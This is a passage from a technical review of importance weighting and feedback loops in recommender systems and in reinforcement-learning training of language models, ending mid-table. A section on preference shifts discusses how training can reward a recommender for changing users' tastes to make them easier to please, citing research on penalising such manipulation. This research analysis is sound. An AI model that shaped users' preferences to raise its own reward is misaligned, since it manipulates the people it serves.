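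Ordinary exploration does not reveal the better outcome. If the service keeps showing B 1% of the time, its log has success rates of 59.7% for A and 50.2% for B, which seems to confirm the choice of A. Moving towards B in small steps also looks bad. The service's value drops to 0.52 when A's share has fallen to 60%, and returns to 0.60 only when A's share is down to 20%.

A long A/B test might work. If each listener responds to their own listening history, B will eventually succeed 70% of the time in a group that hears only B. If listeners respond to what is popular across the whole service, a small test group will not show that rate.

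### When retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they later receive. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces itself. In the two-item service, showing only A and showing only B are both stable, but only the second is optimal.

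Their main theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the training loss rises away from its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For each of the theorem's conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which that condition fails and retraining never converges.

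The two-item service does not meet the condition because its estimated value is a straight line in A's share, with no curvature. An engineer can add curvature by subtracting (γ/2)(s − 0.5)² from the estimated value, where s is A's share. A change of 1 in s changes the gap between the success rates by 0.5, so any γ above 0.5 makes retraining converge. With γ = 0.6, A's share goes from 90% to 58%, 32%, 10% and then zero, and the service reaches the better outcome.

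This penalty pulls the service towards an even split. If a penalty of the same strength is instead applied to distance from π_0's 90%, the service ends up showing only A. Many of the safe learning methods described earlier keep new versions close to the logging policy, so they can preserve this kind of bad outcome.

Retraining can also converge to a stable point that isn't the best one. With γ = 1 and the even-split penalty, the service always settles at 20% A, where its value is 0.60 instead of 0.70. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is sufficiently curved and the model has only a weak effect on the data.

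In one of their examples, the optimal model exaggerates its predictions. The model predicts whether a coin lands heads from a feature X that is −1 or 1. It predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, so its predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Retraining converges to a stable model with θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads when X is 1, which is the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, although the true probability is then 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes easier to predict.

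### Oscillation, mixtures and change from both sources

If people tire of what they hear often, the service may never settle on a stable mix of items. Suppose there are two items, A and B, and each one's success rate is 0.6 minus 0.2 times its share of displays. When A has 90% of displays, A succeeds 42% of the time and B 58%, so the next version shows almost only B. B's rate then falls to about 40% while A's recovers to about 60%, so the version after that shows almost only A. Each new version has an estimated success rate near 0.6 but an actual rate of about 0.4, whereas an even split would achieve 0.5.

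Smaller steps solve this problem. Liang and Vlassis's local policy improvement with β = 0.1 takes A's share from 90% to 65% and then to 50.4%. Older data can also help, since a log pooled from an almost-all-A version and an almost-all-B version puts both items near 50%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier versions as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Old data can therefore reduce swings that the service itself causes, but they are misleading when users change for outside reasons.

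Some problems have no stable model, and finding one that exists can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by drawing at random from the versions produced by a *no-regret* learner. Such a learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same data, and a uniform mixture of its versions becomes stable however people respond. The alternating service is not a no-regret learner, because it earns 0.4 while always showing A would average 0.5 on the same data. But stability is a weak standard, since showing only A in the earlier example is exactly stable and still loses 0.1 per display.

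The result weakens if a policy also changes which situations users get into next. Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that, in that setting, a mixture of versions can always reach a point where no small change looks better. Larger changes may still look better, and Mandal gives an example where some larger change looks better whatever the mixture. If policies have only a limited effect on how users move between situations, there is also a limit to how much better larger changes can look. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that learns only from interactions with the deployed versions can always eliminate this gap.

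In practice, both kinds of change happen together. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models each round's data as a mixture in which a share α comes from outside sources and the rest responds to the model. Repeated retraining can then remain stable under a response 1/(1 − α) times as strong as before, so an outside share of one half doubles the limit. But the stable model moves as outside conditions change, and the total loss from lagging behind it grows with the distance it moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works when outside conditions change slowly but fails when they shift widely and often.

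### Searching for the best outcome

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an operator can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces. Checking that a model is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* that methods that converge to stable models can keep losing reward indefinitely. The service that shows only A loses 100,000 successes per million displays.

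Their algorithm uses a limit on how strongly people can respond to identify models that might be much better, and tries them. Suppose the operator of the two-item service knows that A's success rate changes by at most 0.3 and B's by at most 0.2 as their shares go from 0 to 1. From a log with 90% A, the operator can then infer that the value of always showing A is between 0.54 and 0.60, and the value of always showing B is between 0.34 and 0.70. An optimistic learner tries B because its value might be as high as 0.70, while a pessimistic learner, like those in the PAC-Bayesian work, keeps A because B's value might be as low as 0.34.

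The search can take a very long time. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average loss that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)) after T deployments, where d measures how many dimensions the set of nearly optimal models spans. With d = 5, halving the bound takes 128 times as many deployments.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares repeated retraining with its own algorithm in a small simulation with four actions. An action's reward equals the probability that the policy gives it, so a uniform policy earns 0.25 whichever action it takes, while a policy that always took the same action would earn 1. Repeated retraining started at the uniform policy and stayed there. The paper's algorithm, which tests how small changes to the policy affect the environment, steadily improved the policy.

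Chandak and colleagues try to predict a policy's future value from the log without deploying it. They assume that users change according to a fixed rule, so a policy's value in the next period depends on its current value and on which policy runs in the meantime. Their method, OPEN, first uses importance weights to estimate a new policy's value in each past period. It then fits how that value changes from one period to the next, giving more weight to periods in which the deployed policy's choices closely matched the new policy's.

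Without the second weighting, a log from a robot that mostly ran would make walking appear to wear out the motors. In several simulated domains, OPEN often predicted future value better than methods designed for outside change. But OPEN needs periods in which the deployed policy acted somewhat like the new one, and a log with 90% A contains almost no data on listeners who have heard B every day.

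### Weights over a user's whole history

When each user responds to their own past recommendations, importance weighting can in principle correct for the change. The unit of data becomes a user's whole history instead of a single display. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe this approach in their work at the software company Adobe. A history's weight is the product of the ratios for all its choices:

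w = Π_t π(a_t | x_t) / π_0(a_t | x_t)

Here x_t includes what the user has seen and done so far. The product gives more weight to histories that the new policy would tend to produce, including any effects the recommendations in those histories had on the user.

The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the weight is 2^20, or about a million. In the two-item service, moving from 10% B to an even split gives an average squared weight of 2.8 for a single display. For a history of 20 displays, the average is about 750 million, so a useful estimate would need billions of histories. Even a move from 10% to 20% B gives an average squared weight of 8 after 20 displays and 38,000 after 100.

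Theocharous and colleagues mostly use a per-step version, which multiplies the reward at step 5 by only the first five ratios. If each ratio is 2, that reward's weight is 32, instead of about a million with all 20 ratios. This lowers the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased, but the reward at step 20 is still multiplied by all 20 ratios.

Large systems therefore usually drop most of the product. In YouTube's recommender, Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation. This corrects for how likely the old policy was to show the video, but not for how the old policy's earlier recommendations had changed the user. The learner therefore evaluates its next choice on users already changed by the old policy, as in the two-item example. Whole-history weights would not help in that example if listeners responded to overall popularity, because the log contains no histories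 from a service where B was popular.

The choice of reward also matters. Theocharous and colleagues distinguish clicks per visit from clicks per visitor. If each visitor comes once under one policy and 30% of them click, both figures are 0.3. If each visitor comes five times under another policy and clicks once, clicks per visit fall to 0.2 but clicks per visitor rise to 1. A system that treats every visit as coming from a new user would rank the first policy higher.

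### Do recommenders change what people want?

Field experiments show that recommendation algorithms change users' behaviour, but the evidence that they change attitudes is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how often 1,256 users of X saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After ten days, the users' feelings towards the other party had shifted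 by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

These results are compatible, because Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post and Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking. Neither experiment followed users through years of retraining, and political attitudes may be harder to move than tastes in music. The fall in time spent on chronological feeds may also be a change only in the measurements, of the kind Pagan and colleagues describe.

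Even if a shift is real, people disagree about whether it is harmful. In the two-item example, when listeners have heard only A, plays of A succeed 60% of the time and plays of B 50%, so the service is right to play A by their present tastes. If they had heard only B, plays of B would succeed 70% of the time and they would have little interest in A. Playing only B leads to more successes, but the service shapes its listeners' tastes in both cases.

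Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that designers should predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before deploying it, and penalise unwanted shifts. One of their proposals is to treat changes that would occur without the system's interference as safe. In simulations, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. Choosing a no-interference baseline is difficult because a chronological or random feed also influences people. Users may also welcome some changes that the system causes, as when a listener discovers jazz through recommendations.

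*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to define good behaviour when preferences can change. Every definition either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it rules out useful systems. The problem also affects chatbots that learn from user feedback.

The dispute also affects whether engineers should want the full correction. With accurate whole-history weights, training would reward a learner for making users easier to please, much as the optimal coin model gains by making outcomes easier to predict. Keeping only the current ratio removes this direct incentive to change users for later gain. The learner can still change them by accident, and later versions will train on the results.

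## Has the correction reduced feedback effects in simulations and live systems?

Importance weighting has made recommenders less likely to repeat earlier choices, both in simulations and in a live test at YouTube. Its effect on the range of items shown is less clear, since it made users' recommendations less alike in one simulation and more alike in another. The live tests at YouTube, Kuaishou and Taobao did not compare weighted and unweighted recommenders that each trained on their own logs for many rounds, so the evidence on how the correction affects repeated retraining comes mostly from simulated users.

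### Simulated loops without correction

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and every user picked one item they had not picked before. Users knew their own tastes almost perfectly but favoured items near the top of the recommended list. A user would choose the tenth item on the list over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

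Chaney and colleagues simulated some recommenders that were trained once and others that were retrained at each of 90 steps on all earlier choices. To measure sameness, they paired each user with the one whose profile in the recommender was most similar. They divided the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked, then subtracted the same figure for an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. After a single training, sameness rose slightly and then fell back to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, sameness rose above that level for every recommender except a random one, and it kept rising without a matching gain in how much users liked their picks. The users who benefited least generally had the most excess sameness.

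They also measured how unevenly users' choices were spread across the catalogue. Two recommenders could make users equally alike and still differ on this measure. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found a sharper contrast in simulations based on Amazon purchases. Retraining increased the variety of each shopper's purchases but reduced variety across all shoppers, and demand shifted to a few popular products. This can happen if two shoppers who each bought two products, four in total, both switch to the same three. Each then buys more products, but together they buy fewer. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) runs simulations of this kind for two years with monthly retraining, and varies how often users follow the recommendations.

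In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests changed in response to recommendations. The system chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring the item moved that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. They measured how far the user's interests moved from where they started.

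Every recommender except a random one soon settled on five items. The user's interests changed faster under a recommender that knew their current state exactly than under two learning algorithms that had to experiment, and they changed slowest under random recommendations. Importance weights improve a system's estimates, but in this simulation even perfect knowledge of the user did not prevent the change. The result depends on the strong assumption that interests have no limit and move to an extreme for any item the system keeps showing. Continually adding new items stopped the change under random choice and both learning algorithms, provided the catalogue grew fast enough.

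### How YouTube applied the correction

Chen and colleagues applied importance weighting to one of several YouTube models that nominate videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate ranking model then selects which nominations users see. The reward was the sum of a user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, but if the user did not click the video, the reward was zero.

The engineers could not record propensities, because they did not control many of the recommenders that contributed to the log, and some of those always chose their top video. They trained a second output of their neural network to predict which video the system would show in a given context. Like Strehl and colleagues, they treated the mix of recommenders as a single random policy. They trained this output on every recommended video, including ones that users ignored, but trained the recommendation policy only on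 videos that earned a reward. Because the propensities are estimated averages across recommenders, the proof that version weighting is unbiased does not cover them.

The weights use only the ratio for the current recommendation, not the product over a user's whole history. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that this shortcut changes total reward by an amount at most proportional to the average distance between the old and new policies. The error can therefore grow as the correction moves the new policy away from the old one. Chen and colleagues also capped each weight at about 20. Self-normalised weights and a penalty on KL divergence brought no further improvement.

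The correction weights were first tested in a simulation with ten items, whose rewards ran from 0.1 to 1.0 after rescaling. The logging policy showed the worst items most often and earned 0.40 on average. Without the correction, the learned policy earned 0.55 and chose the best item only 4.5% of the time. With the correction, the policy learned to choose the best item.

A page of recommendations needs several good videos, however, and the standard correction concentrates on one. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objective. If the system draws K times from policy π and removes duplicates, a video appears on the page with probability

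α(a | x) = 1 − (1 − π(a | x))^K

Training for this probability multiplies each record's usual weight by K(1 − π(a | x))^(K−1). With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with almost no probability and 3.3 for one with a probability of 10%. It falls below 1 at about 17% and is practically zero at 50%. Once a video is likely to appear on the page, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others. This *top-K correction* assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's reward does not depend on the other videos shown.

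In a simulation with two places to fill, the best two items had rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the other eight had rewards of 0.1 each. The standard correction gave almost all the probability to the best item and hardly distinguished the second-best from the rest. The top-K correction gave both good items substantial probability. Its objective is highest when the policy chooses the best item about 53% of the time and the second-best about 47%.

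### What YouTube's live tests found

The live tests introduced one change at a time.

| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration data in training | No exploration data | +0.07% | – |
| Standard importance weights | Weighting by reward alone | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard importance weights | +0.85% | −0.16% |
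| Cap raised from about 20 to about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% | – |

For the exploration test, the engineers divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. One of the small groups got recommendations drawn at random from the model's better candidates. The test model trained on records from this group and the 90% group, while the control model trained on records from the 90% group and the other small group. Both models had the same amount of data, but about one in twenty of the test model's records came from the random policy. An earlier test had found that this amount of randomness did not significantly change viewing time by itself.

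The test of standard weights is the most direct live evidence on whether a model favours what its predecessors showed. Weighting nearly tripled the share of nominations that fell outside the control model's most-nominated videos. Viewing time did not change significantly, and users watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people enjoyed the service more, but people may also have spent slightly less time on each video.

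The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%. Later tests varied K, the number of recommendation slots the correction assumes. Reducing K from 16 to 1, which restores the standard correction, lowered viewing time by 0.66%, and reducing it to 2 lowered viewing time by 0.35%. K = 32 performed about as well as 16, and K = 8 did slightly better. Loosening the cap probably hurt performance because it gave too much influence to a few rarely shown videos that happened to earn high rewards. Adding up the gains in the table would be a mistake because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each successful change became part of the control for the next test.

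Few users received the weighted recommendations, so although the weighted model retrained continuously during the test, nearly all of its training records came from the unweighted control model. The test is therefore closer to one corrected retraining, repeated on fresh data, than to a closed loop in which the weighted model learns from its own log. It does not show whether the less familiar videos would have kept their larger share in such a loop.

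YouTube later adopted the correction, so its production system trained on logs from corrected versions. The engineers ran the tests of K and the cap during that period, but both sides of each comparison used weights. They did not report running an uncorrected loop alongside the corrected one.

### Why a shared log hides long-run effects

A/B tests can mislead when both models are trained on records from both groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains that a model trained on mixed records differs from the one that would result if every user received the same version.

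If the two-item service gives half its users a corrected model and half the reward-weighted one, then after one retraining the corrected model shows only B and the other shows B 11.8% of the time. B makes up about 56% of displays in their shared log. When the reward-weighted model retrains on that log, it shows B 60% of the time, a share it would need about 15 retrainings to reach on its own log. The corrected model is now ahead by 0.04 successes per display. With separate logs it would be ahead by 0.09, so sharing the log cuts the measured benefit by more than half.

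*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes the same problem for a new algorithm that promotes recent content. The old algorithm also learns about that content from the responses of the new algorithm's users. To avoid this, a company can keep separate logs or assign each country to one algorithm.

In a live test on a large short-video platform, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023, *Long-Term Value of Exploration*) trained one model only on logs from a recommender that explored and another only on logs from the usual recommender. They then ran both models in the same non-exploring system, so that any difference in performance came from the training data. The model trained on exploration data led in user satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months, so a test lasting a few days would have missed most of the gain. Importance weights may also produce gains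 that grow over time, because they lead a system to show and log less familiar items, but this test did not vary the weights.

Another of their tests divided the videos as well as the users, because a video that became popular in one group would otherwise spread to the other. In the exploring group, the system reserved some places on the page for new or little-watched videos. Over three months, the number of videos with more than 10,000 positive responses rose by 48%, and the number with more than 10 million rose by 54%. Su and colleagues counted only the responses a video received after it had left the exploration programme, so the extra promotion did not directly inflate these figures.

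### Causal adjustment for feedback loops

In simulations, Krauth and colleagues repeatedly retrain a weighted recommender on its own log. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The recommendations at one step influence the ratings users give. The recommendations and ratings together determine the next model, which determines the next recommendations. Users' true preferences influence every rating but affect recommendations only through the models.

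Earlier ratings therefore influence new recommendations only through the previous model. Correcting a record requires only the probability that the previous model would recommend that item to that user. Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) weights each rating by the inverse of this probability when it trains the next model. These are version weights, applied to errors in predicting ratings instead of to a policy's estimated value. They make the log resemble one in which the system had chosen items at random.

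Many services never recommend the same item to a user twice, so a pair of user and item has zero probability after its first appearance. Krauth and colleagues fill the gap with the rating from that first appearance. This is valid if ratings do not change over time, if one recommendation does not affect the ratings of other items shown at the same step, and if every pair had some chance of appearing at some step. When the system shows one pair at a time, the weight is

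W = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/p]

where N is the number of possible pairs, s is the step at which the pair appeared, t is the current step, and p is the pair's probability at step s. The term t − s makes up for the later steps at which the pair could not appear again.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, 50 steps have passed, and one pair appeared at step 20. If the system chose at random, every pair has a weight of 100. This pair's weight is 44 if the system was ten times as likely as random choice to show it, and 663 if the system was a tenth as likely. Plain inverse weighting would give 10 and 1,000, so the adjustment for repeats also makes the weights less extreme.

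Krauth and colleagues compared CAFL with two other models in two simulated services, one adapted from Chaney and colleagues and one built from MovieLens film ratings. The first model was uncorrected. The second showed the results of training without a feedback loop: it trained on ratings of randomly chosen items but still recommended the items with the highest predicted ratings. In both services, CAFL predicted ratings and ranked items more accurately than the uncorrected model. The model trained on random items was usually more accurate than CAFL, partly because its data effectively contained more information.

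CAFL affected the similarity of users' recommendations differently in the two services. In the MovieLens simulation, the uncorrected loop made users' recommendations more alike than training on random data did, and CAFL reduced this extra similarity. In the service adapted from Chaney and colleagues, both CAFL and training on random data made recommendations more alike than the uncorrected loop did, so the loop had apparently kept them more varied. The correction brings a model closer to what it would learn without the loop, which may mean more or less variety.

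Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, so the excess sameness they measured could come partly from the type of model rather than the feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues similarly conclude that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

In a further experiment with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. A fixed formula, rather than the trained model, chose the items in this log. It made each user's 100 highest-scoring items ten times as likely to appear as the others, so every unseen item kept a reasonable chance of appearing. The experiment therefore tests one correction of a changing log under good conditions, and doesn't show what the corrected model would recommend next.

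### Live systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent recommenders generate the code for a video or product step by step, as a language model generates text, and can record the probability of each choice. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou. For videos that OneRec recommended, the engineers use the probability recorded at the time to make the correction. Kuaishou's older pipeline is too complex for them to recover its probabilities, so they leave its records uncorrected by setting the ratio of new to old probability to 1.

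The correction in OneRec is also only partial. For videos that users liked, the training rule caps the ratio at 1. If the new policy is 20 times as likely as the old one to recommend a video, its weight would be about 20 at YouTube but only 1 in OneRec. The rule can reduce the weight of videos the new policy is less likely to recommend, but it cannot give extra weight to those the old policy rarely showed. OneRec also keeps training directly on videos users have seen, partly to stop the model from moving too far from its starting point.

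The engineers limited the updates because standard training can produce a huge change, even with a ratio of 1, when a user dislikes a video that the model already gives a tiny probability. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) finds that a few such records can dominate training and make it collapse. Clipping the ratios more tightly does not solve this, because a ratio compares two probabilities and doesn't show how small both are. Clipping also prevents some records from contributing to training at all.

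By the time of the report, OneRec served 25% of Kuaishou's traffic, so it had a large log of its own to train on. A live test compared training only on the older pipeline's records with training on a mix of those and OneRec's records, with about the same total number of records in each case. The table shows changes relative to the previous version of OneRec in Kuaishou's main app.

| Measure | Older pipeline's records only | With OneRec's own records |
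|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Time watching videos | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |

Including the system's own records improved most measures, though watch time improved less. Both groups used the same training rule, so the test does not show whether weighting those records helps.

In another test, the new version of OneRec handled every request from 1% of users. Likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 13% to 31% compared with the previous version, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main app and by 37% in Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version of it. This is a large narrowing of what users watched, even though the system records the probabilities of its own recommendations. Anyone measuring only engagement would have judged the new version a clear success. The cause of the narrowing is uncertain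 because the new version also differed in architecture and training.

*AIGQ* (2026) reports a live test at the shopping site Taobao of a model that suggests search queries. Updating the model daily on users' clicks raised the click-through rate over ten days. The test compared updating with not updating, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's method to several recommendations in a row, which could capture some of the effects that the single-step shortcut ignores. All its results come from logged data, and it lists the lack of a live test as its main limitation.

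### Which studies followed a corrected loop

| Study | Importance weights | Source of training records | Main evidence on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Preliminary test only | Each recommender's own simulated log | Narrowing |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Each recommender's own simulated log | Changes in users |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, with estimated propensities | Almost entirely the control model's live log | Favouring what was shown before |
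| Krauth and colleagues | Yes | Each recommender's own log in the main simulations | Favouring what was shown before, and narrowing |
| Su and colleagues | Not tested | Separate live logs for three months | Narrowing |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Partial | Live logs from OneRec and the older pipeline | Narrowing |

Krauth and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on a recommender that applied the correction in successive rounds. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting with repeated retraining and found that it could increase users' benefit and reduce sameness at the same time, but they call this result preliminary and give no figures. Haddouche and Sakhi used image labels to simulate a series of corrected versions and measured how close these versions came to the best policy. In all three studies, the users' preferences or the correct labels stayed fixed. Jiang and colleagues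 let users' interests change but did not test weighting.

None of these studies was designed to detect whether a system gradually departs from what its designers want. That would require a measure of success separate from the training reward, such as regular user surveys. Su and colleagues based their satisfaction measure on predicted survey responses, but they used it to study exploration.

A stronger live test would compare weighted and unweighted training, as YouTube did, keep the groups' logs separate, as Su and colleagues did, and run for months. But a group with 5% of users collects 5% of the data, so its estimates have standard errors about 4.5 times as large as they would be with every user. A small test could therefore make importance weighting look less effective than it would be across the whole service.

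## Does the correction carry over to language models trained on user conversations?

Importance weighting applies in principle to a chatbot, because the model assigns a probability to every reply. But the weight for a whole reply is a product of hundreds of ratios, one per token, and often varies too much to be useful. Developers therefore weight tokens separately, limit how far each update can move the model, or train only on fresh conversations. None of these methods helps when the reward is a poor measure of what the developers want, or when the users who rate replies differ from those who don't.

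### A reply as a single action

In a chatbot's log, the context is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. The reward is some sign of the user's reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a suggested edit that stays in the user's code, or continued use of the product. The model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities. The propensity of the reply is the product of those probabilities, so its importance weight is a product too:

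w = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_0(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the conversation so far, y_t is the reply's t-th token, and y_<t is the part of the reply before it.

Suppose the new version gives every token of a 500-token reply a probability 2% higher than the old version did. Each ratio is 1.02, so the reply's weight is 1.02^500, or about 20,000. If every probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Real ratios vary from token to token. If they scatter independently around 1 by about 10%, then 1,000 logged replies of this length carry about as much information as 7 replies from the new version itself.

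Developers have one advantage over the operators of recommenders. If they keep the old model and the full prompts, they can calculate a reply's propensity long after the event. But Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, note that the software that serves a model and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities. Small errors compound over a reply, so an error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 500-token reply by about 65%.

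### Weights for tokens and for whole replies

Most research on these weights concerns a much shorter gap than the one between two deployed versions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a large batch of replies, a program or another model scores them, and the developers use that batch to update the model in several steps. After the first step, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, corrects for this by giving each token its own ratio.

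A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text that led up to it. Suppose the old version opened 10% of its replies with a question and the new version opens 90% that way. The opening gets a weight of 9, but the tokens after it get only their own ratios, so training weights what follows a question as if such openings were still rare. YouTube's recommender used the same shortcut, keeping only the ratio for the current recommendation.

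*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value by A T² κ. T is the number of tokens, A is the most that one token choice can change the expected reward, and κ is the largest KL divergence between the two versions at each position, averaged over positions. With 500 tokens and A = 1, the bound is below 1 only if κ is below 0.000004. A bound above 1 is uninformative when rewards run from 0 to 1.

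*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) weights each token by the product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point. This removes the bias, but late tokens in a long reply can have very large weights. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), token weights and whole-reply weights are both unbiased, but for different objectives, and only the whole-reply objective is the reward that the new version would earn.

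Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, propose a compromise called GSPO, which replaces the whole-reply weight with the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example, this reduces the weight from 20,000 to 1.02. The new weight is stable, but it is not the one the IPS proof requires.

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) gives the stronger of two arguments against token weights. If a right answer and a wrong answer begin with the same words, token weights treat those words identically in both, but a whole-reply weight can differ between the two, as the reward does. The other argument is that the log contains only one draw from each next-token distribution, so the weight cannot correct anything. This is unconvincing because IPS averages over many contexts and never needs two draws in the same one.

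The next table gives each weight for the reply whose ratios are all 1.02.

| Weight | At token 100 | At token 500 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 20,000 | 20,000 | Extreme variance |
| Whole reply, truncated at 20 | 20 | 20 | Undercounts replies the new version favours |
| All tokens so far | 7.2 | 20,000 | Extreme variance late in the reply |
| Single token | 1.02 | 1.02 | Ignores how the earlier text came about |
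| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 1.02 | 1.02 | Removes most of the correction |

### Effects on the stability of training

GRPO and GSPO also clip more strictly than a simple cap does. They exclude a well-rewarded token or reply from the update once its ratio rises above a set range, and a badly rewarded one once its ratio falls below that range. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO's range ran from 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a 500-token reply, the upper limit corresponds to a whole-reply weight of only 1.22, so the reply in the table would have no influence if it had earned a high reward.

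Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that activates only some of its components for each token. After each update, about 10% of the components the model activated for the same text had changed, which made the token ratios swing widely. GRPO trained normally only when the engineers forced the model to reuse the components it had activated before the update. GSPO did not need this, and it scored higher on mathematics and programming tests with the same amount of computing, while excluding roughly a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as GRPO.

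Later experiments suggest that the stability comes mainly from the clipping and that the weights have little effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing the weights from GSPO while keeping the clipping gave learning curves that mostly overlapped with the originals. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar result for GRPO over 300 training steps. A method with neither weights nor clipping collapsed unless a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

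*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) inverts the ratios for tokens in successful replies, which is the opposite of correcting for off-policy data. Ordinary ratios give the largest updates to tokens whose probability has already risen and the smallest to those that lag, so the model's choices narrow too quickly. Inverting the ratios made training more stable and improved results in mathematics and coding.

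In all these experiments the two policies are only a few updates apart, so the correct weights are mostly close to 1 and leaving them out makes little difference. A developer who trains on conversations from a version deployed months earlier cannot rely on this result, but the whole-reply weights are also likely to be unusable when the policies are that far apart. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) proposes using the effective sample size, which gave the figure of 7 replies above, to judge how much off-policy training a batch can support.

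### Training each generation on earlier successes

Developers can also omit the correction weights and fine-tune each model on its predecessors' successful outputs. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They were modeling how people post a chatbot's better answers online, where developers later collect them as training data.

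The researchers gave the model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains: restacking blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling robots on Mars (Rovers), and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). A program checked the plans, and the researchers trained each new generation on the valid plans from all previous generations. The table shows how many puzzles each generation solved, averaged over three runs.

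| Domain | Base model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 154 | 196% |
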